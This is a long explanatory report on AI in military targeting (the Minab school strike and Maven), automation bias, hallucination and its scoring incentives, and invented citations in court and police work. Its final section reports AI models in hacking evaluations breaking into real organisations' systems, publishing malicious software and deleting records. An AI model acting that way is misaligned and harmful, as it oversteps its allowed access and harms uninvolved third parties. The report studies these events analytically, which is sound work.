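Coons and Reed had already introduced a bill in June for a framework to guide the military's use of AI, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026). Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, raised the ship incident in an October letter to Trump that was mainly about his own reported use of Grok. They wrote that the near miss "could have easily precipitated a war with China", according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform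 military operations questioned by House duo*, and asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November.

By early December 2026, news reports had mentioned no result from the senators' request. An inspector general could have begun work without announcing it, particularly in a case involving secret intelligence. Investigators with full access could settle several of the open questions fairly easily by reading the analyst's exchange with the chatbot and comparing it with the manifest.

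## What part did AI play in the missile strike on the school in Minab?

Whittaker's other military example concerns Project Maven, a programme she opposed while working at Google. The Pentagon set it up in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google agreed that year to supply software to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in the footage. In spring 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract, and in early June Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. The walkout by 20,000 employees came five months later, on 1 November 2018, so it cannot have ended the contract.

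Besides her worry about bad data looking reliable, Whittaker recalls warning at the time that systems like Maven would shorten deliberation. The staff letter argued mainly that Google should not be in the business of war, which would apply even to a system that never makes a mistake. Whittaker's warning is about mistakes, so readers can check it against what has happened since.

### From drone footage to target lists

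Palantir has run the project since Google left, according to Democracy Now!. The software that grew out of it, the Maven Smart System, not only labels drone footage but also combines more than 150 sources of data, including satellite images, radar and intercepted communications, in a single program for military staff. It also proposes and ranks targets, recommends weapons and prepares plans for strikes. Senior US officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said the Pentagon used the system in that war to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons.

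The kill chain is the military's term for the steps from finding a target to striking it. Intelligence analysts and imagery specialists work out what is at a site. Planners called targeteers then consider how to attack it, lawyers assess whether an attack would be legal, a commander approves it and a crew launches the weapon. Maven now comes between the original intelligence and the later reviews, so a lawyer or commander may see a site mainly as Maven presents it.

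Early reports said that Claude, Anthropic's language model, which is built into Maven, played a large role. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. But Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint from the New York Times, says that Claude does not directly create targets. Heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in choosing them. Unlike in the case of the false report about the Chinese ship, nobody has reported that a language model invented anything about Minab.

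### The strike and the death toll

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city of about 80,000 people in southern Iran. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. The school had 403 pupils, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some were children of officers at the neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, and others came from local families.

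Published death tolls range from about 150 to more than 180, partly because news outlets interpret Iranian state media's figure of 168 differently. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives it as the total number of deaths, whereas Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives it as the number of children killed and adds 14 teachers.

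Later counts are lower and agree more closely. Amnesty International counted 156 deaths, including 120 children. ABC Color, writing nine months after the strike, also lists 156 dead, made up of 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. United Nations investigators attributed at least 178 deaths to two American strikes that day, 22 of them in the city of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. There is no final official count, but 156 is the best-supported number. Many reports call the building a girls' school, although 73 of the 120 pupils in ABC Color's count were boys.

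### How a school stayed on a list of military targets

The school stood on land that had once been part of the Guard's base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 the school had its own entrance and a fence separated it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and posted on social media. Anyone trying to find out what the building was could have done so from public information.

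The US military's main target database still listed the site as a Guard facility. In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official database, so the note never reached the commanders who chose targets. According to The Decoder, the database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

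NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a New York Times report that targeting officials had relied on seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is puzzling because images of that age would date from about 2019, when a commercial satellite had already photographed the football pitch. The military's images may have been older or less clear than the report suggests, or someone may have seen the pitch and not thought of a school, since military bases can have football pitches too.

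Later checks are meant to catch outdated entries in the target database before they lead to a strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs the database, and when its data is old, intelligence officers are expected to verify it against newer images or data from the agency that handles satellite imagery. Staff can also check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, a procedure called target vetting. Vetting is optional, though one former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign. It is still unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab site.

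CNN's reporting from July is more damaging to the commanders. Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that critical databases contained warnings that information on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the mistake.

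The Pentagon had also removed most of the people whose job was to limit harm to civilians. It had built up teams to do this after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, and around 200 people once worked on the programme. Hegseth cut the staff of several of these teams by roughly 90%, and the team at Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that ran the war, went from ten people to one. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the programme's methods included mapping where civilians were before an attack. Current and former officials told her that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year.

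No member of such a team looked at the Minab site before the strike. These reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine in recent years. The officials who described this were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. A specialist looking for nearby civilians would have had a good chance of noticing a school with 403 pupils, but would also have had more than a thousand other sites to review.

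### What the Pentagon and the UN have found

Within a week of the strike, two initial military assessments indicated that the United States was responsible. After a strike of this importance, the Defense Intelligence Agency normally carries out a third, deeper review of all the relevant intelligence, but the Pentagon had not ordered one by early July. One official told CNN that a separate investigation had replaced it. A general from outside Centcom led that investigation and submitted findings in April to Centcom, which has held them since.

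The Pentagon still had not published its findings in late November, according to ABC Color. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told Pentagon staff they intended to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The House and Senate were both considering provisions that would force its release. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, linked the damage to an American attack in testimony in May, but the government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump said in July that he did not think a conclusive report was possible.

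Much of what outsiders know about the inquiry therefore comes from a Bloomberg investigation published in September, which also appeared as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials directly involved in the inquiry described an accumulation of small failures. They cited the outdated information, the compressed schedule and the cuts to civilian protection, and said some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven. The officials spoke anonymously and said they were limited in what they could share. Their account is the best available, but outsiders cannot read the inquiry's report, which could give AI a larger or smaller role.

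That month, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile aimed at the base having missed. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission judged that those who directed the strike were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. The White House dismissed the body behind the mission as unserious, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

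The UN mission said that the Americans had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and that they had failed to verify it properly. Most discussions of AI and Minab leave this out. It is consistent with the story about the database, since planners who believed the building was a Guard facility would have found it easy to believe that a commander was inside. But it would mean that the site was on the list for a second reason, which may have had nothing to do with Maven.

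### Software, data or people

The officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information on potential targets, but could not explain where this expectation came from. Palantir, which denies that its software was at fault, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract says.

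Palantir's reply is a reasonable defence against the charge that Maven malfunctioned, because failing to detect stale data was not a fault if nobody had asked for software that does so. But the reply also supports the officials' account, because it confirms that a check some staff thought they had did not exist. Former senior officers now work for Palantir inside Centcom's headquarters, keeping the software running, so somebody there could presumably have explained its limits to the people using it.

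After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said these functions had already caught some anomalies. Such a check was therefore technically possible within months, but this does not mean Palantir should have supplied it earlier, since companies often improve a product after an accident that was not their fault.

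Many people with military experience blame humans rather than AI. Former military officials quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* pointed to outdated data that people had compiled and fed into Maven. In March, officials familiar with the early inquiry thought new technology was an unlikely cause and human error was more likely, according to Samaa TV. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Centcom, believes a human made the final decision. Cooper has said that people always make the final decision on what to attack and when.

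AI could have contributed even if all of this is true. As in the ship case, having people approve each step was not enough. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high throughout the human reviews. Each reviewer could have stopped the strike, but if they were all working from the same wrong entry, adding more reviewers would have made little difference. Petraeus's point is about who bears responsibility, and it doesn't explain why that person believed the building was a legitimate target.

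Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven when Google's staff were protesting against it, does not blame the technology, and he has as much reason as anyone to defend it. He said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also described targeting as a neglected career that had declined over two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If he is right, the military gave its remaining specialists a tool that produced far more targets when it already had too few people to check them.

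Bloomberg reported that staff wrongly assumed the software would warn them about old data, while CNN reported that there were warnings and commanders overrode them. Both accounts could be right if the warnings were in the databases but did not appear in Maven, or if the staff who prepared the list and the commanders who approved it knew different things. The difference matters for judging AI's role, because commanders who had overridden one set of warnings might well have ignored another from Maven. The staff's assumption about the software would then have mattered much less.

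### Would the school have been hit without Maven?

People classified the site as military and failed to update the entry, so the original mistake did not require AI. Similar errors happened long before Maven. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and military databases still listed the embassy at its previous address. In Syria in the mid-2010s, American target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

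There is also no evidence that Maven misclassified an image of the school as a barracks. Pentagon data published in 2024 suggests that it makes such mistakes. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. But the database had the wrong label for the Minab site before anyone entered the site into Maven. More accurate image recognition would have helped only if someone had used it to check the label.

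AI could still have been a cause by making so many strikes possible so quickly. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but people involved in the inquiry said Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

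Taken literally, the CSIS figure implies that without Maven the Americans would have hit about 100 targets that day. The Minab site would have been hit that day only if it ranked among the 100 most important. It may have, because the Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list and planners apparently believed that a senior commander was there, but nobody has published the ranking. If the site ranked lower, the strike would have come later, and a delay of even a few days could have saved most of the children. Schools rarely stay open once bombs are falling, so a later strike based on the same error would probably have hit an almost empty building.

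There are good reasons to doubt this argument. A staff with months to prepare could have compiled 1,000 targets without AI, and the Guard's bases had not moved. The White House might also have insisted on the same number of strikes without AI, and exhausted planners working by hand could have checked each site even less carefully. Commanders also chose to use the time Maven saved to hit more targets, when they could have used it to examine each one.

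The argument that Maven gave people false reassurance holds only if somebody at Centcom skipped a check of the site that they would otherwise have made, because they trusted Maven to do it, and if that check would have found the school. It is easy to believe that a check would have found the school, given the painted walls and the website. The only evidence that somebody skipped one is the officials' general statement that some personnel relied too much on AI. No public account names a person or a decision that ties this reliance to Minab. A record of who opened the entry for the Minab site, what Maven showed them and how long they looked at it could settle much of this.

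On the evidence so far, AI quite likely contributed to the strike by speeding up the selection of targets. It is plausible, but much less certain, that AI also contributed by making staff less vigilant. NDTV goes too far when it writes that the Pentagon knows its overreliance on AI was behind the tragedy. The officials Bloomberg interviewed named overreliance on AI as one of several failures, and the evidence doesn't show that it was the largest.

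### How well Whittaker's old warning fits

Her warning about deliberation fits the strike well. Work that had taken hours took minutes, and the officials who described the inquiry listed lack of time as one of the causes. But Maven was only one source of the time pressure. The White House ordered an overwhelming attack, and according to The New Indian Express, the collapse of negotiations with Iran shortly before the war left planners only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets.

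The part about bad data looking reliable fits this case less well. The data was bad and the reviewers trusted it, but the site had been in an official military database for years, and officers trusted such databases long before anyone added AI to them, as the embassy bombing shows. Maven may have made the entry more convincing by presenting it alongside current information from many other sources, and the staff who thought Maven screened out old data had a further reason to believe the entry. Nobody has yet shown that either effect influenced the decision to strike the school.

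An experimental Air Force targeting AI is a clearer example of what she feared, because the software itself gave bad results high confidence scores. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson said that it had been right only about 25% of the time in real conditions while rating its own confidence at 90%. He blamed its training data. At Minab, the misplaced confidence seems to have come mostly from people.

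The programme Whittaker opposed analysed drone video at the time. She could not have known that it would become a system for choosing targets across an entire war, though the protesters argued that the military could easily put the technology to deadlier uses later. Her general concern was that a faster system would leave people less able to notice when its information was wrong. That concern has held up better than the assurances Google's managers gave their staff in 2018 that the technology would not be used to launch weapons.

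Minab is a strong example of careless use even if Maven worked exactly as Palantir designed it, and that carelessness is harder to fix than a malfunction would have been. The military used the system to prepare strikes faster than it could check them, with one person left on the Centcom team responsible for protecting civilians, and some staff were counting on a safeguard that did not exist.

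## Why do people act on wrong answers from AI systems?

The false report about the Chinese ship and the strike on the school in Minab both fit the definition of careless use, but the errors had different sources. In the ship case, the chatbot gave a false answer, and nobody has reported an error in the cargo list itself. At Minab, the software passed on a false database entry. People also gave the chatbot more authority than its reliability warranted, because they planned an armed boarding based on its unchecked answer. People may have given the software too much authority at Minab as well, though the evidence there is thinner.

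These failures need different remedies. A chatbot that never said anything false would have prevented the ship report, and an up-to-date target database would have prevented the failure at the school, but neither would have prevented both.

Giving a system too much authority is a failure even if all its answers are right. A program that is right 95% of the time may be useful for suggesting which report to read first but far too unreliable for choosing buildings to bomb. An English police case may be an example. Derbyshire Constabulary allowed its officers to use Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to draft reports and summarise information. The police watchdog for England and Wales, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026), is investigating an allegation that a detective used AI to create policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations. The allegation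 would be serious even if all the AI's answers were right, and the watchdog has not said that any were wrong.

### Why language models state falsehoods so confidently

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent explanation of hallucination. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI. The paper argues that false statements first arise when a model learns from text, and that they persist because of how developers test models afterwards.

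In the first stage of training, a model learns which sentences are likely. It becomes very good at spelling, because spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times. Birthdays follow no pattern, so nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. If a birthday appears only once in the training text, the model has little chance to learn it, but it still learns what a sentence about a birthday looks like. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

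Their proof compares writing statements with sorting them into true and false. Suppose someone takes a set of statements, half true and half false, and sorts them by the probability a model gives each one. If the model sorts badly, it must also write badly, because it gives false statements about as much probability as true ones. The error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in sorting, minus two corrections that are usually small. This holds even if the training text contains no mistakes, though real training text does contain them.

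A model could still avoid every error by answering "I don't know" to everything, so the proof doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Developers train models further after the first stage, and could teach them to decline when unsure. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. They looked at ten widely used tests, and nine gave one point for a right answer and no points for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, compared with 0 for "I don't know". Specific guesses also do better than vague ones, since "30 September" might score a point and "sometime in autumn" cannot. This would explain why a false answer so often comes with an exact date or a full citation.

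"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence it should have before answering. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better to say it doesn't know. An answer with a 90% chance has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6, so the model should give it. Under the usual scoring, the model would do better to give both answers, because wrong answers aren't penalized.

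The argument about testing is persuasive, but it is based on incentives. Kalai and colleagues did not retrain a model under the new scoring and measure how much less it hallucinated. The penalty can also help only if something inside the model distinguishes uncertain answers from reliable ones. A model that gives a 95% probability to a false statement will make the statement under either rule. Nobody outside the US military knows whether the model's answer about the ship was uncertain or confidently wrong, but the usual scoring could plausibly have contributed. An honest answer might have been that the list did not show what the equipment was for, and most tests would give that answer no points.

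### How often are current models wrong?

A single error rate would mean little because the rate depends heavily on the question. Some old weaknesses have gone. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "two" or "three" over ten separate attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that works through problems in steps before answering, spelled the word out and reliably counted one.

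Facts about little-known people are a harder test. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus asked a series of models for his biography, and several models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, made no errors. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, got two facts wrong. One Chinese model replied that there was no widely recognised person of that name, so it made no errors but gave no information. The test covered only one person, and newer models have come out since, so it is better evidence that models can avoid such errors than of how often they make them.

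Giving a model access to search reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that look up documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those tools are now out of date, and current ones are probably better. But in April 2026, a US appeals court dealing with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI product from Westlaw's publisher, warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted suppliers.

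An AI system that makes fewer errors does not necessarily lead to fewer accidents, because people check a reliable system less. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more mistakes with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

### Why people accept the answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. It can lead people to act on bad advice, as the ship analyst did. It can also lead them to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, as officials suspect happened with some staff who used Maven.

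The usual explanation is limited attention rather than stupidity or laziness. Someone who has checked fifty answers and found them all correct has a sensible reason to spend less time on the next one, which is dangerous only if that answer is wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds that language models differ from older automation because their advice comes with fluent explanations, which make it more credible. A cockpit warning light, for example, comes with no explanation.

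*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the military cases. In May 2025 the researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet saw a picture of an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadet then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

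In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and young members of the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages understate the bias because they include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the rates when the advice was wrong, and got 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, so both groups still resisted bad advice most of the time.

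Kahn and colleagues think military training explains at least part of the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Another possible reason is that the public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar. A third is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, so they had more reason to trust their own judgement, although the statistical model is meant to adjust for that.

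Both groups also failed to switch to correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which the researchers call algorithm aversion. This figure is hard to interpret because it counts everyone who did not switch, and judging by the number of trials, that probably includes many people whose first answer already agreed with the AI. But distrusting a machine can cost lives. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected its output.

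Doctors show a similar pattern to the cadets. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI. In only 67 of 560 assessments did they change their minds to agree with the AI about whether a sample was above or below a 25% threshold. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Those 38 errors are about 7% of all the assessments, a rate that a hospital could easily overlook but that is high enough to matter to patients.

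The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. This is worrying for an office where accepting a chatbot's answer takes one click and checking it means reading the original intercepts.

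Participants in the aircraft and tumour experiments formed an opinion before seeing the advice, which was a short answer without a chatbot's explanations. The ship analyst seems to have asked the chatbot first. For both reasons, the experiments may understate the problem in ordinary office work.

### Do expertise, warnings and explanations help?

Experts seem less prone to automation bias when they are doing their own job. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. All four had tested experts on tasks from their own field. Many of the other nine had used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in, say, whether a stranger would reoffend. Three of the nine had tested experts on realistic tasks and found a much weaker bias.

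A little knowledge of AI may be worse than a lot or none. Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to trust it too much, and those who knew the most were better at judging when to rely on it. An organisation that gives everyone a chatbot and a one-hour introduction could therefore create the users who need the most supervision.

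People often turn to a chatbot because they lack expertise in the subject, which also makes it hard for them to judge the answer. A nuclear engineer would not need to ask what a pump on a cargo list was for, but an intelligence analyst might, and experience in other kinds of intelligence work would not help them much in checking the answer.

An AI system's explanations can increase over-reliance on its answers, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Readers can check a chatbot's claim if it points to the supporting line in a document, but they mostly have to take three paragraphs of plausible reasoning about a ship's cargo on trust. The same research found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance.

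In the aircraft experiment, labels stating how reliable the adviser was affected cadets but made almost no difference to the comparison group of young civilians. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. The civilians changed theirs in 11.7% and 11.4% of trials, respectively.

### Invented cases in court

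Courts have warned lawyers about invented citations since 2023, which provides a large but imperfect test of whether warnings work. The first famous case was Mata v. Avianca, a New York personal injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them after checking with ChatGPT again, and submitted copies of the decisions that ChatGPT had also written.

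The court fined them $5,000, and the case was reported worldwide. Judges then issued standing orders on AI, and professional bodies published ethics opinions and ran courses. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, observes that the problem has persisted anyway. The database, run by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, listed 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Most of the American cases involved people representing themselves, who may never have heard the warnings. But American cases involving lawyers also rose, from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

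These are counts of decisions, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly. As more lawyers use AI, the number of failures could rise even if the average lawyer becomes more careful. The list also includes warnings and some unconfirmed cases. So does a British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. Still, 361 lawyers is a large number after three years of publicity about the problem.

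Lawyers' failure to catch invented citations is especially striking because a citation is easy to check. A lawyer can look up a case in a minute or two, and lawyers were expected to read the cases they cited long before AI. Some errors take longer to find. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations. Another 26% misdescribed real cases, and a lawyer who only confirmed that the case existed would miss those.

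National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that a lawyer in a New York trademark dispute filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. He said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. When the court demanded an explanation, his answer contained another false citation, and so did his next proposed brief. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case, and in October the court ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

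In court, the opposing lawyer has every reason to look for mistakes, and many invented cases come to light that way. Intelligence agencies mostly lack this protection. An intelligence report on a foreign ship stays secret, so nobody on the ship can read it and object.

### The football match that never took place

West Midlands Police provides the clearest civilian example of a false AI answer passing through an organisation. On 16 October 2025, a safety group run by Birmingham's city council followed the force's advice and decided to ban supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match against Aston Villa in the city on 6 November. After an outcry, the group asked the police for a written report so that it could reconsider the ban on 24 October.

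That report said Maccabi Tel Aviv's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), the head of the police inspectorate, says that one interviewee traced the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had blamed "social media scraping" when he spoke to members of parliament in December, and on 6 January 2026 he told them that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. He corrected this a few days later and retired that month. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that he did not intentionally mislead the committee, because nobody had told him about Copilot, but criticises him for not finding out.

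The invented match did not cause the original ban, because it first appeared in a report written a week later. But other AI-derived claims may have played a part. On 10 October, six days before the ban, a senior commander sent the safety group a letter that the committee found contained questionable information about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, some of it gathered through an AI search. One claim was that people had been thrown into a river. The later report blamed the Israeli fans for this. Dutch police told Cooke that only one person was thrown into the water, a Maccabi supporter apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Neither inquiry specifies which of these claims came from Copilot and which came from people misremembering or exaggerating what they had heard.

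Several people could have caught the error by looking up the fixture online. A member of staff researched the intelligence, a senior officer compiled the report, and someone at the most senior level of the force approved it. But the force skipped the people whose job was to check. Part of the material had not gone through its intelligence department, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match was not involved in writing the report.

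Cooke and the committee both blame confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. People are less likely to question a false answer that supports their plan than one that conflicts with it, whether it comes from a chatbot or a colleague. This bias may have mattered more here than too much trust in a machine, because most of the eight errors Cooke lists made the Israeli fans look more dangerous than they were.

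According to The JC, the force suspended its use of Copilot after the affair and planned new training. In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a member of staff, who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not yet reached any findings.

### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

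Organisations usually respond to such cases by promising that a person will review whatever AI produces. The protection this gives depends on how many errors the reviewer catches, which depends on how much time they have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office receives 1,000 AI-written reports, 20 of which contain a serious error. A reviewer with time to trace each claim to its source might catch 90% of the errors and miss 2. A hurried reviewer who catches only 50% misses 10. If AI also makes it possible to write ten times as many reports, 200 will contain a serious error, and the hurried reviewer will approve 100 of them.

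A better model helps less than it seems to if people check its work less carefully. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 1,000 reports, and a careful reviewer misses 2 of them. If a better model makes only 10 errors, but the staff trust it so much that they catch only half, 5 get through.

The evidence that haste makes people accept more bad advice is weaker than this example might suggest. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often the medical experts gave up a correct judgement, which stayed at about 7%, though it made their estimates worse when they did. But the experts still had the tissue in front of them, even with a short deadline. A reviewer of an intelligence report may have to request the original data from another agency, and a tight enough deadline leaves no time for that check.

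If the hurried reviewer lets 10 errors through and a second reviewer, working independently, catches half, 5 remain. But if both consult the same wrong database, as may have happened at Minab, the second could catch none. Using another AI system as the second reviewer doesn't guarantee independence either. *Trusting the Tool* studies whether language models rely too much on the assurances of other software. After three rounds of AI review, the New York lawyer still had 14 cases that did not exist.

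## Is the fear that AI will turn on people without scientific basis?

Whittaker's phrase "sem fundamento científico" ("without scientific basis"), as quoted by Correio Braziliense, could mean several things. She may have meant that no AI system has acted against its makers' intentions, that no present system could cause a catastrophe by doing so, or that nobody has a sound method for estimating how likely a future catastrophe is. These claims need separate answers because a good deal of evidence emerged in 2026 about how AI systems behave, but much less about what later ones will do.

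### Have AI systems acted against their makers' intentions?

AI models have repeatedly entered the systems of real organisations. After OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its model Claude had entered real organisations' systems. In August it found a seventh such run, from January.

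Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's system, but stopped when it found the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after trying and failing to abandon its task. When Anthropic began notifying the victims in July, the two it could reach had not noticed the attacks.

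Human carelessness made all of this possible. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests, left the machines online. The models ran without the safeguards that protect ordinary users, which is normal in such tests, and their instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. Nobody noticed for months. Anthropic had given internet access to a system that can hack, without checks to match the harm it could do. This was careless use in the same sense as the Pentagon's.

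At first, Anthropic thought the incidents were mostly due to carelessness. In July it judged them closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It told Congress much the same in a letter it later walked back, according to a list of complaints about the company in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

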